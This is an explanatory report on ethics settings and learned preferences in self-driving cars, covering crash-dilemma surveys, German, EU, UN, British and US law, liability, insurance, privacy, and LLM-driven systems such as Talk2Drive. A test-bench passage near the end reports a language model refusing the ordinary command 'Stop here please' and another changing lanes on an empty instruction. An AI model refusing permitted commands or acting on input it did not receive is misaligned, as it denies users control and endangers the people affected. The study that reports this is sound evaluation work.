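Soltanzadeh and colleagues warn that without an ethics setting, the outcome of a crash would depend on learned software whose decisions are hard to predict and may look random. A designer can avoid this by programming the car to brake in a straight line, but that is also a choice about who gets hurt.

In the tunnel problem, a car that brakes in a straight line hits the child, as would a car set to protect its passenger. If the obstacle is a stationary lorry and there is a pedestrian beside the road, the car set to protect its passenger swerves and hits the pedestrian, while the braking car hits the lorry and endangers its passenger. Straight-line braking therefore tends to protect people beside the road rather than those in front of the car, and it protects passengers when the only alternative is a wall. Its advantage is that the car never compares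 the people involved and anyone can predict what it will do, so a pedestrian on the pavement knows that it won't swerve there to save somebody else.

A lottery is another way to avoid ranking lives. In *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues asked 516 Australians in 2021 what a car should do in six crashes. Participants received information about the legal position and could choose an outcome or have the car pick one at random with equal chances. The random option was the most popular in five of the crashes, with between 47% and 58% of the votes. In the sixth, the car could seriously injure a motorcyclist wearing a helmet instead of killing somebody, and 42% chose the injury while 37% chose the lottery.

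In one case, the car had to kill either its passenger or an innocent bystander. About 55% of participants chose the lottery, 30% chose to kill the passenger and 15% the bystander. Of those who didn't choose the lottery, two-thirds chose to kill the passenger. In the American survey, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. The difference may have more to do with the bystander's innocence and the available answers than with nationality. Among people who already owned a Level 2 car, 26% chose to save the passenger, compared with 12% of others, as one would expect if owners imagine themselves as the passenger.

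The lottery's popularity is some evidence that many people don't want anyone to rank the victims. It may also reflect a wish to avoid an unpleasant question. Rafiee and colleagues called the option an "Objective Decision System", a name that could have attracted votes if participants saw it. A lottery can also lead to more deaths. In the sixth crash, the car had to kill either one pedestrian or three passengers, so a random choice would kill two people on average, whereas choosing the pedestrian would kill one. Unlike straight-line braking, a lottery could also send the car towards somebody who would otherwise have been safe.

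### A default that owners can change

In spring 2019, Kassens-Noor and colleagues asked 1,473 students and staff at a large university in the American Midwest whether a self-driving car should learn the respondent's morals or adopt society's ethics, "as governed by law or chosen by hundreds of thousands". Of the answers, 54.4% favored the respondent's morals and 45.6% favored society's ethics.

The survey is weak evidence for a personal ethics setting. The question didn't mention crashes or third parties, and participants couldn't answer that the car should have no such values. The answer about society combined the law with popular opinion, which may disagree. More than half of those who started the survey didn't give complete answers, and the sample wasn't representative even of the university. Participants who chose society's ethics were slightly more willing to ride in self-driving vehicles,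 but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as age, sex and general attitudes to the technology. This is not evidence that either choice of ethics would attract many more riders.

Formosa's compromise, a mandated default that users can partly change, is appealing because opinion is so divided. He bases it on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Defaults matter because many people never change them.

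In the prisoner's dilemma example, which uses invented figures, the average risk is 2 deaths per million riders under a strict mandate to minimise harm and 3 if everyone is selfish. Suppose instead that minimising harm is only the default, 10% of owners switch to the selfish setting, and everyone's risk rises in proportion to the share who switch. The average risk would then be 2.1. A default that most owners keep would therefore provide most of the benefit of a mandate, and might put off fewer buyers.

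It would be unfair, however, because the selfish 10% would face a risk of 1.2 while everyone who kept the default would face 2.2. If that became widely known, more owners would probably switch, and the average risk would rise towards 3. The state could reduce the incentive to switch by limiting how much owners can favour themselves. It could remove it entirely by letting owners change the default only in favour of people outside the car, which would still allow Millar's old driver to sacrifice herself for a child.

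## What the law allows and who is liable

German law already comes close to a one-way rule. Since 2022, a driverless car in Germany may not put its occupants' safety above that of people outside it, but no rule expressly forbids the reverse. The law is less settled in other countries. Even where a setting is lawful, courts would have to decide who is liable for a resulting death.

### Germany's ethics commission

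In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission that included lawyers and philosophers. Its 2017 report put human life above animals and property. The commission said that in an unavoidable crash, the software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also ruled out "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several. Under its rules, people whose travel creates the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

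The members disagreed about offsetting. One side relied on a Constitutional Court judgment about hijacked planes, which held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because that would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The other side replied that nobody knows in advance who the victims of a car crash will be. They argued that if software that minimises casualties lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including the people it eventually kills. The commission kept its ban but thought minimising harm might be permissible when several people are already in imminent danger, as when a car is about to hit three people and can steer to hit only one of them.

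### Which settings German law rules out

The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system "designed to avoid and reduce harm". If the car can't avoid harming something, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives "on the basis of personal characteristics".

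*Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree from the German transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr), sets out the details and adds the rule that people outside the car may not rank below its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

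Neither text mentions owners' settings, but together they rule out several of the settings that philosophers and engineers have proposed.

| Owner's setting | Lawful in a German driverless car? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the passenger's life to spare a deer | No | Human life comes before animals |
| Minimise property damage, even at the cost of a life | No | Human life comes before property |
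| Save children first | No | Age is a personal characteristic |
| Ethical Knob above 0.5 (egoistic) | No | People outside would rank below occupants |
| Ethical Knob at 0.5 (fewest deaths) | Unclear | The act has no rule on numbers |
| Ethical Knob below 0.5 (altruistic) | Perhaps | The decree forbids only favouring occupants |

The act left out the commission's ban on offsetting, but it doesn't require cars to save the larger group either. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting, so a carmaker that programmed it would take a legal risk. Even with the knob at 0.5, a default that saved the passenger whenever the numbers were equal would probably break the Mercedes rule.

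The altruistic setting is legally doubtful because the decree gives the highest priority to everyone's safety, including that of the occupants. The commission also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others. This principle would matter most if the car carried a passenger who had not agreed to the setting.

The law limits everyday risk-taking more firmly. The car must keep the following distance that the traffic code requires and adapt to speed limits. When somebody else has right of way, it must stay more than three seconds from a collision with them, unless the maker can justify a different value. It must also assume that other vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. If the car in the earlier lorry example used that figure, its minimum gap on a dry road would rise from 30 to 35 metres. An owner could still choose a longer gap or gentler acceleration.

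Few private owners could use such a car. The decree allows it to drive only in approved areas. Its keeper must arrange a full inspection every 90 days and a daily check that begins with a test drive. A master mechanic, an engineer or someone with a similar qualification must do both. These conditions suit fleet operators, so German law currently governs which settings robotaxi companies, rather than families, may choose.

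### The European Union and the United Nations

A maker could not lawfully sell a fully automated car with a selfish crash setting in the European Union. The European Commission's (2022) rules for approving these vehicles contain both of the main German bans. The car may not weigh people by personal characteristics, and it may not rank people outside it below its occupants. Like the German act, the regulation doesn't settle whether a car may hit one person to save several.

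The law does require the car to take account of how vulnerable other road users are. A setting that gives cyclists extra room fits that requirement well, because cyclists have no bodywork to protect them. Extra protection for children is harder to classify. Children are physically more vulnerable than adults, but a car that recognised children in order to favour them would be making decisions based on age.

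Different rules apply to Level 2 cars, whose drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" under the United Nations regulation on driver assistance. A maker can therefore sell driving profiles for these cars if the authorities approve them, as the dispute over Tesla's speed offset showed.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for cars that drive themselves, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules cover Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve cars before sale and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless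 more than a fifth of them object.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's requirement that, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The requirement doesn't rank passengers against pedestrians or settle whether two injuries are more severe than one death. Much would depend on the maker's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A maker could probably defend offering a choice of comfort settings by testing the least cautious one, but would struggle to defend a setting that makes the car kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk.

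The new rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so authorities could reach different conclusions about the same setting. The drafters are also still deciding who counts as a road user. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

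The older UN regulation on Level 3 lane keeping, with its three conditions for swerving, leaves an ethics setting much less room.

### Britain and the United States

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally. The government must also publish safety principles, with the aim that these cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

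The act has no rule on ethics settings, but a maker would have to show that its car was safe and legal on every setting an owner could select. That would exclude settings that make the car drive recklessly, but it doesn't determine whether the car should prioritise a passenger or a pedestrian. The act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself. It is unclear whether this protection would cover a death that resulted from a setting that person chose.

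A maker could probably sell a car with a personal ethics setting in the United States. As of March 2026, according to Sidley, no federal regulation was specific to automated driving. A bill introduced in February, the SELF DRIVE Act, would create a clearer federal framework. State laws vary. Arizona requires driverless cars to obey traffic laws and to reach a low-risk condition, such as a safe stop, if the system fails, but its law doesn't cover whom to protect in a crash.

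The UN rules won't change this automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides what to adopt through its own process, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text. The main federal constraint is therefore NHTSA's power to act against safety defects, which applies to everyday risk-taking as much as to crashes and led Tesla to withdraw rolling stops.

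### The same crash with a driver, a programmer and an owner

None of these rules settles who would be guilty of a crime. Contissa and colleagues compare a human driver, a car with a fixed program and a car with an Ethical Knob in the same three accidents. The table shows whether the law could justify or excuse the person who chose to keep the car on course.

| Deaths if the car stays on course, or swerves | Human driver | Programmer of a fixed setting | Passenger who set the knob |
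|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians, or one passer-by | Yes, because the driver only let them die | Doubtful | No, the car must minimise deaths |
| One pedestrian, or the passenger | Yes, by necessity | Only where necessity covers people who aren't in danger | Possibly, by necessity |
| Several pedestrians, or the passenger | Yes, by necessity | No | Possibly, by necessity |

In the first accident, the legal distinction between acting and omitting helps the human driver but not a programmer or a passenger who set the knob before the trip, because choosing in advance to stay on course is as deliberate as choosing to swerve.

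Necessity is a defence for somebody who harms another person to escape a danger. Its terms differ between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements:

1. The person faces a present danger of serious injury that they didn't cause and can't otherwise avoid.
2. The harm they do is proportionate to that danger.

A driver who can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall can meet the first requirement of the necessity defence, because the driver is in danger. A programmer deciding in advance what the car should do is in no danger and is choosing between two strangers. Legal systems disagree on whether necessity covers the programmer. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who argues that the law doesn't generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others.

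The German commission gave a related reason for treating drivers and programmers differently. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may still find that the driver isn't to blame. The court makes that judgment afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, so a programmer can't turn it into a general instruction. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler discussed such a case, in which a driver could no longer stop and could only choose whom to hit. Kohler thought the law should certainly not punish the driver, but that doesn't mean a legislature should require every car to make the same choice.

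A passenger who sets the knob chooses in advance, as a programmer does, but has their own life at stake, as a driver does. Contissa and colleagues therefore think that necessity may excuse a selfish setting, even one that kills several pedestrians.

Their argument treats the timing of the choice inconsistently. They deny the passenger the excuse of a mere omission because the choice came before the accident. But nobody was in danger when the passenger turned the knob, so by the same timing there was no present danger either. A defence lawyer could compare the setting to an electric fence, which is put up in advance but works only when an intruder touches it. The comparison is weak because an intruder has done something wrong and the pedestrian may not have.

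The necessity defence also depends on who is in the car. If an owner sets the knob to protect passengers and then rents the car to a stranger, the owner is as safe as the programmer when it crashes, and the stranger, who is in danger, did not choose the setting. Necessity can extend to saving close relatives, so an owner whose child was riding alone would have a better case.

Necessity also requires proportionality, and Contissa and colleagues themselves doubt that the defence would cover a setting that sacrifices a pedestrian to avoid a remote risk to the passenger. English law is stricter. Its courts have generally refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder since 1884, when a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy.

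### Whether a setting moves the blame to the owner

Besides deciding criminal guilt, the law must settle who compensates the victims. In The Conversation, David Tuffley argued that car makers would want owners to choose the rule their car follows. If a maker programs a car to do the least harm and the car kills somebody, the maker has decided that this person should die and may be liable. If the owner chose the rule, the maker can argue that the owner should pay. Tuffley conceded that a court might still fault the maker for offering the choice. He also mentioned that a law could protect makers without involving owners by limiting makers' liability, as some laws do for vaccine makers.

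Patrick Lin, whose list of possible settings Tuffley used, saw the same shift as a danger to owners. In *Here's a terrible idea* (2014), he argued that an injury resulting from an ethics setting may be "premeditated if it's foreseen". An owner who selects "protect me above all" may have had weeks to think, compared with half a second for a driver who swerves in panic, and the setting is a written record of the decision.

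Lin's point is strongest for absolute settings, because the owner has specified what should happen to the pedestrian. It is weaker for an owner who turns the knob slightly in their own favour and will probably never have such a crash. Foreseeing a death is different from intending it, and in English murder law, for example, a jury may infer intent from foresight only if death or serious injury was virtually certain. A lesser charge based on recklessness or negligence would be more plausible, and a civil claim wouldn't need proof of intent. Contissa and colleagues note that even a passenger excused by necessity might have to pay compensation.

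Contissa and colleagues think the car's maker should have no greater liability than the maker of an ordinary car, as long as every position on the knob is lawful. If the knob allows an unlawful choice, both the passenger and the maker are liable. A maker selling in several countries would therefore have to change the knob's range at some borders, since a position that may be lawful in Arizona would be unlawful in a driverless car in Germany.

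A new European Union product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A pedestrian injured by a defective product can claim from its maker, and neither a waiver signed by the owner nor any other contract between the maker and somebody else can remove that right. The pedestrian would still have to show that the setting, or the way the car carried it out, was a defect.

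### What an insurer would charge

Contissa and colleagues note that an insurer could limit its cover for a selfish setting instead of charging a higher premium. That would be a poor solution if it left an injured pedestrian without compensation. Compulsory insurance exists partly to prevent this, and the German decree requires it for driverless cars too. In Great Britain, a 2018 act makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to wait while the owner and the maker argue about the setting. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

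The extra premium for a selfish setting that affects only crashes might be small. If one car in 100,000 faces a dilemma each year, the setting causes one additional death outside the car each time, and the insurer pays €2 million per death, then the setting costs the insurer €20 per car per year. A setting that also made the car less careful at every junction could cost far more, and the insurer could measure that cost from ordinary claims. An altruistic setting would reduce claims from pedestrians but might increase claims from passengers.

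### Moral profiles as personal data

An insurer that bases premiums on a car's settings has to know those settings, and so learns something about the owner's morals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions and "religious or philosophical beliefs", among other things, but it doesn't list moral traits.

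Whether a moral profile counts as sensitive data probably depends on its form. An owner who picks "Kantian" from a menu of ethical theories has more or less declared a philosophical belief. A knob setting of 0.4 reveals less, since the owner may have chosen it to get a lower insurance premium. Answers to a long series of dilemmas could reveal a lot, such as a religious conviction that killing is worse than letting die. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal protected information only indirectly. That ruling makes it risky for a carmaker to treat dilemma answers as ordinary customer data, although a court could still decide that a preference about crashes isn't a philosophical belief.

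If the profile is sensitive, the maker will normally need the owner's explicit consent to store it. The profile could still be used in court, because the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data where a legal claim requires it. A bereaved family suing the owner would have reason to ask for the profile, and so would a maker trying to show that the owner chose the outcome.

Driverless cars must keep records for regulators. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr decree, only the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the authority responsible for the operating area may use these records, and only to check that the car and its operator meet the conditions of their approval. The authority can also require makers to give it access to their software and algorithms, which would let it see how a setting works. After a crash, the owner of a Level 3 car must arrange for certain data to be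 passed to anyone who needs them for a claim. Those data show when control passed between the driver and the system, but not which ethics setting was active.

The UN draft also requires cars to record safety-related data in standard formats and to protect that data against unauthorised access, according to Sidley. Investigators would need the active setting to understand why a car swerved, but not the owner's answers from which the software calculated it. A maker could delete those answers once the owner had confirmed the setting. A court could then learn that the car gave its passenger a weight of 0.4, but not how the owner had chosen between a doctor and a homeless man.

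## Setting in advance compared with learning on the road

Configuration ends when the owner confirms the settings, but every later drive gives the car more evidence of what the owner wants. For example, an owner who chose a long following gap on a questionnaire may press the accelerator every morning to shorten it. A car that learns after deployment uses this evidence to change how it drives.

### From a correction to a new setting

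A car can learn on the road when its owner takes over the driving, corrects the speed with a pedal, rates the trip afterwards or asks for something different. A pedal correction shows which way the owner wants the car to change and roughly by how much, whereas a poor rating may not show what was wrong. But pedal corrections need pedals and somebody in the driving seat, so a fully driverless car would have to rely on ratings and spoken requests.

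Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, built a cruise control that learns the owner's preferred following gap from pedal corrections. It keeps a table of the preferred gap at each speed, initially filled in from the owner's manual driving. When the cruise control is on, the owner can press the accelerator to shorten the gap or the brake to lengthen it. The software ignores very brief presses, estimates the gap the owner was aiming for, updates the table at that speed and smooths the neighbouring entries. It then moves any entry outside a safe range back to the nearest limit. In a driving simulator, the system reduced driver interventions by up to 62.8%.

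Corrections are an imperfect guide, because people react late and then overcorrect. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Porsche engineers describe software that learns a speed for each stretch of road. To allow for late reactions, it extends a pedal correction backwards by up to three seconds of travel. To allow for overcorrection, it averages the corrected speed with the car's own. If the car does 80 km/h where the driver pushes it to 90, it will do about 85 on the next trip. If the driver pushes it to 90 again, it will do 87.5 on the trip after that.

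In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance tried the ordinary system and then the learning one on a 4.5-kilometre rural road. The share of driving time with a driver's correction in effect fell from 54.68% to 22.97%, and 40 of the 43 rated the learning system's speeds higher. Some of the drop in corrections came because the learning system kept a speed offset that drivers of the ordinary system had to enter again on each trip. The share of time drivers spent using the pedals, a better test of the algorithm, fell from 22.32% to 12.04%. Everyone used the ordinary system first, so practice may also have helped.

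For *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) recorded one driver's corrections to cruise control in a Renault on a French motorway. The driver made three round trips: one on cruise control without touching the pedals, one driving manually, and one on cruise control with permission to press the accelerator. The driver tended to press it when stuck close behind a slower vehicle and well below the desired speed. From 140 overtakes, the software learned to predict which of three acceleration patterns the driver would want, and it was right in 89% of test cases. The researchers compared its predictions only with recordings, so nobody has yet shown that this driver would leave the pedal alone if the car accelerated as predicted.

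### Spoken requests in a real car

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, tested Talk2Drive in a Lexus with self-driving software. The driver speaks, and GPT-4, running in the cloud, writes a short program that changes the target speed and how the car follows its path. The car rejects any program with invalid code or a target above the speed limit. Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* points out that the language model adjusts features the car already has and doesn't do the driving itself.

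After a trip, the driver can comment on it, for example that the car went a little too fast. The car saves the request, the program and the comment as text and gives them to the language model with the next request. If the driver has reacted differently to similar requests, the latest reaction takes priority.

Participants rode on closed tracks without knowing whether the car was using Talk2Drive or a simpler system that responded to keywords such as "accelerate". They took over the driving whenever they were dissatisfied. The table shows the share of trials with a takeover, first for the keyword system and then for Talk2Drive.

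| Scenario | Direct request ("Drive as fast as you can") | Strong hint ("You are driving too conservatively") | Mild hint ("I feel a bit motion-sick right now") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 33% → 7% | 63% → 20% | 77% → 31% |
| Junction | 33% → 11% | 71% → 29% | 48% → 21% |
| Car park | 7% → 0% | 20% → 0% | 67% → 24% |

The same team later moved the language model into the car. In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller model that also processes camera images of the road. Seven people gave at least five instructions each for accelerating, changing lanes and turning left. They made every trip twice, once with the new system and once with fixed default settings, without knowing which was which. With the new system, takeovers fell from 19.44% to 5.56% of trips for direct instructions, from 12.12%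 to 6.06% for less direct ones and from 36.11% to 8.33% for hints. These percentages are consistent with totals of 24 takeovers with the default settings and 7 with the new system, in 105 pairs of trips.

Both comparisons mainly measure the benefit of understanding a request, because the default settings ignored what people said and a keyword system can't interpret a remark about motion sickness. To measure learning, the team ran each system with and without its memory of earlier trips. For three Talk2Drive users, memory cut the takeover rate from 14% to 7%, 23% to 8% and 29% to 18%. Three users of the on-board system took over on 24.44% of trips without memory and 6.67% with it. Takeovers fell in both systems, but six people on test tracks are too small a sample to estimate the size of the effect for owners in general.

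Memory may not always help, either. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, gave a language model memories of its own simulated drives. With no memories, it completed 51% of motorway merges without a collision. They tested two memory designs with ten sets of eight practice drives, and each design beat 51% with only one of the ten sets. Even with that set, the model scored 66% and 67% with the two designs, but 80% when given irrelevant text of similar length. The model was small and old, and an owner's comments may be more useful than the model's own experiences. But a test of memories built from an owner's comments should also include irrelevant text, to check whether the content of the memories helps.

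Satisfied drivers can also teach the car dangerous habits. When Talk2Drive crossed a junction without yielding, the average time to collision was 0.94 seconds. This is below the paper's safety threshold of 1.5 seconds, although the paper describes it as above. The human drivers in the comparison were also below the threshold, at 1.14 seconds. If a driver praised such a crossing, the feedback stored in memory would make the car more likely to repeat it.

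### Ten corrections to a following gap

Suppose a questionnaire suggests that an owner wants a following gap of 2.0 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to express the uncertainty. On the road, the owner corrects the gap ten times, to 1.4 seconds on average. If each correction is as uncertain as the questionnaire, all eleven pieces of evidence count equally:

combined estimate = (1 × 2.0 + 10 × 1.4) / 11 = 1.45 seconds

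The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.4 / √11, or about 0.12 seconds, so it is now fairly certain that the owner wants a much shorter gap than the questionnaire suggested. At 25 metres a second, the gap would shrink from 50 metres to about 36. But the car's safety minimum is 1.6 seconds, so it stays 40 metres behind.

The floor stops the car from adopting an owner's dangerous habit, even when the software has estimated that habit accurately. An impatient owner may always have followed too closely, and a car that did the same would endanger the people in the vehicle ahead as well as the owner. The floor also catches gradual change. After two corrections the estimate is exactly 1.6 seconds, and the third takes it to 1.55, although that correction is no more drastic than the first.

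The calculation assumes that the ten corrections are independent. If the owner made all of them on one morning when they were late for a flight, they provide little more evidence than a single correction would, and the estimate should be nearer 1.7 seconds. The calculation also ignores the hours when the owner was content with the gap and made no correction. A better method would count those hours as weak evidence for the current setting.

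How the car responds to later corrections also depends on which number it stores. If it stores its estimate of 1.45 but a limit makes it drive at 1.6, an owner who becomes more cautious and brakes to get a gap of 1.8 will notice no change, because the new estimate is only 1.48, still below the limit. Zhao and colleagues' system avoids this by storing the limited value, so a later request for more room starts from the gap the car keeps.

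### Five points of comparison

| | Setting in advance | Learning on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Data on day one | Answers, test drives or a profile | None from this owner |
| Changing wishes | The owner must change the setting | The car can follow, quickly or slowly |
| Testing before release | The maker can test the settings it offers | The maker must test whatever the car could learn |
| Who chose the behaviour | The owner, if they understood the setting | Often nobody made a deliberate choice |
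| Privacy | A limited set of answers | A growing record of trips, habits or remarks |

A self-driving car needs some initial setting for a new owner's first ride, which it can't get by learning on the road. Learning even a narrow skill can take a lot of driving, as the 140 overtakes by one Renault driver illustrate.

Learning on the road works better when an owner's wishes change or the first answers were wrong, as answers given before any experience often are. In *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues showed 20 people simulated journeys and let them complain, for instance about noise or bumps. The software started with equal weights for travel time, scenery and road condition, and after each complaint it looked for weights close to its current ones that would have avoided the problem. Over three maps, the median similarity between its weights and those people reported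 rose from 0.926 to 0.990, where 1 is a perfect match. The high starting similarity shows that equal weights already suited most people, so there was little left to learn.

A learning car also needs a rule for how quickly older corrections lose weight. If all corrections count equally, an owner who has made 100 must make about 100 more before a new preference counts as much as the old one. Talk2Drive instead favors the latest reaction, so one given in a bad mood can override months of earlier feedback.

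How hard a learning car is to test depends on what it can learn. If it can vary its following gap between 1.6 and 3 seconds, the maker can test both limits and several values between them. A memory of past trips has no such limits, and a car that stores 100 trips and consults eight at a time could use about 186 billion different combinations. In Jia and Li's tests, replacing one set of eight practice drives with another changed one simulated driver from crashing in every hazardous test to driving so timidly that it ran out of time in all of them.

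Spoken requests are hard to test even without memory. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive's code on a test bench with its memory off, using 30 commands and four language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". When the transcript of a request to slow down and move right came through empty, Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 46 metres. The slowest once took 105 seconds. All four models are well behind the current best, but speech is still better suited to stating a preference than to avoiding a crash.

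An owner who picks "cautious" from a menu makes a deliberate choice, but one who presses the accelerator to go faster at that moment may not realize that this also changes how the car will drive on later trips. Participants in Porsche's study found it irritating to undo accidental corrections that the car had learned. Many also wanted the car to explain why it was driving faster or slower than the speed on the display. After a trip, the car could ask whether the owner wants to keep a change it has learned, such as a shorter following distance. Without that confirmation, the maker has a weaker case for blaming the owner. The new EU product liability directive also weakens that case, because it requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

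Setting in advance is also better for privacy, because the maker can delete the answers after calculating the setting. Porsche's software has to store places where the owner regularly drives, and Zhao and colleagues' system uploads driving records to the cloud. Talk2Drive's memory can hold sentences that reveal something about the driver's health, such as the paper's example "I'm on my way to the urgent care". The on-board model reduces this risk because it works without an internet connection, although anyone with access to the car's memory could still read the history.

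### Why crash conduct is different

These comparisons suggest that owners can influence how a car behaves in an unavoidable crash only through ethics settings chosen in advance. A car can learn an owner's comfort preferences on the road because the owner reacts to the ride every day. Unavoidable crashes are too rare for it to learn the owner's moral preferences the same way.

The premise about feedback is sound. At the earlier illustrative rate of one dilemma a year per 100,000 cars, a car that lasts 15 years has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of ever facing one. Collecting ten corrections, as in the following-gap example, would take a single car a million years on average. If a dilemma did occur, a driver who grabbed the wheel in the last half second would be acting on reflex, not considered judgement. Pooling data from a fleet would give more cases, but these would show how other people react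 rather than what this owner wants.

One way round the problem is for the car to simulate a crash on its screen while parked or charging and ask the owner what it should have done. It could repeat this every year and update the ethics setting, so the setting would not have to depend on answers given before the first drive. But this is still setting in advance, because the owner decides before any real crash. The answers have the same weaknesses as those from a configuration session, and the owner will not learn from later experience that they were wrong.

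The other possibility is to infer the setting from how the owner handles everyday risks. Suppose the car is between a lorry and a cyclist, and the owner, who is alone, steers it closer to the lorry. This raises the owner's risk of death by 2 in a billion and lowers the cyclist's by 3 in a billion. If the owner knew these figures and cared only about the two risks, they would be valuing their own life at no more than one and a half times the cyclist's. That corresponds to a position of 0.6 or below on the Ethical Knob. Many such corrections could narrow the range.

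In practice, owners don't know the figures. They may steer away from a cyclist out of habit, or towards one because a lorry is noisy. Most everyday corrections also trade somebody's safety against the owner's time, which is irrelevant in a crash. An owner who squeezes past cyclists to save ten seconds is impatient or careless, but doesn't necessarily believe that cyclists should die in their place. The car could also overestimate an owner's selflessness, because somebody who accepts an extra risk of 2 in a billion for a stranger has not agreed to certain death.

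A car can therefore learn from everyday driving how much room to leave a cyclist, subject to a safe minimum, but everyday driving is too weak a basis for deciding whom to hit. The argument holds if "in advance" means before the crash rather than before the first drive. It shows only that owners would have to choose an ethics setting deliberately, not that they should have one.

### Designs that use both

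For comfort and pace, a car can start from the owner's questionnaire answers and then learn. This works well with a policy that takes preference weights as an input, like the one Surmann and colleagues trained. The questionnaire sets the first weights and later corrections change them, but the network stays the same. The maker can test one network across the whole range of weights, which is easier than testing a different network for every owner.

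*Drive My Way* can follow what the owner wants on a given day without losing their usual style, because a spoken instruction such as "I'm tired" doesn't change the long-term profile. But the car would need another rule to decide when a repeated instruction has become a lasting preference.

A slower design keeps each car's behaviour fixed between releases. The cars collect corrections, and the maker uses them to train a new version, tests it and releases it only after approval. Owners may wait months for a change, but every car runs software that has been checked. Xu and colleagues plan an intermediate design that uses what the software learns to adjust an existing cruise control's settings while keeping its safety barriers.

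### When learning counts as a software update

United Nations Regulation 156 governs software updates in the European Union and many other countries that approve cars before sale. A carmaker must have an approved process for managing updates. Before each release, it must assess whether the update affects any approved system. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. The carmaker must also tell the owner what the update is for and which functions it changes.

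A new version of the driving network clearly falls under these rules, and a package that changes only configuration parameters, such as the limit on a speed offset, can too. An owner who changes a setting within its approved range isn't installing an update, because the authority has already accepted every value in that range. The same reasoning should apply to a car that learns a value within the range.

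A network that keeps learning inside the car doesn't fit the rules well, because the car may stop driving like the one the authority tested even though the maker has sent no software update. Authorities could reasonably refuse to approve such a system unless the maker shows that nothing it can learn will make it unsafe. In the United States, NHTSA would step in only afterwards, if what the car had learned created a safety defect.

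The EU's AI Act contains a possible model for approving cars that learn, although it leaves the approval of cars to vehicle law. Under the act, a high-risk system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider defined in advance and documented in the first one. If vehicle law adopted the same principle, a car approved to learn any following gap between 1.6 and 3 seconds could do so without new approval, but its maker would have to apply again to lower the minimum to 1.4 seconds.
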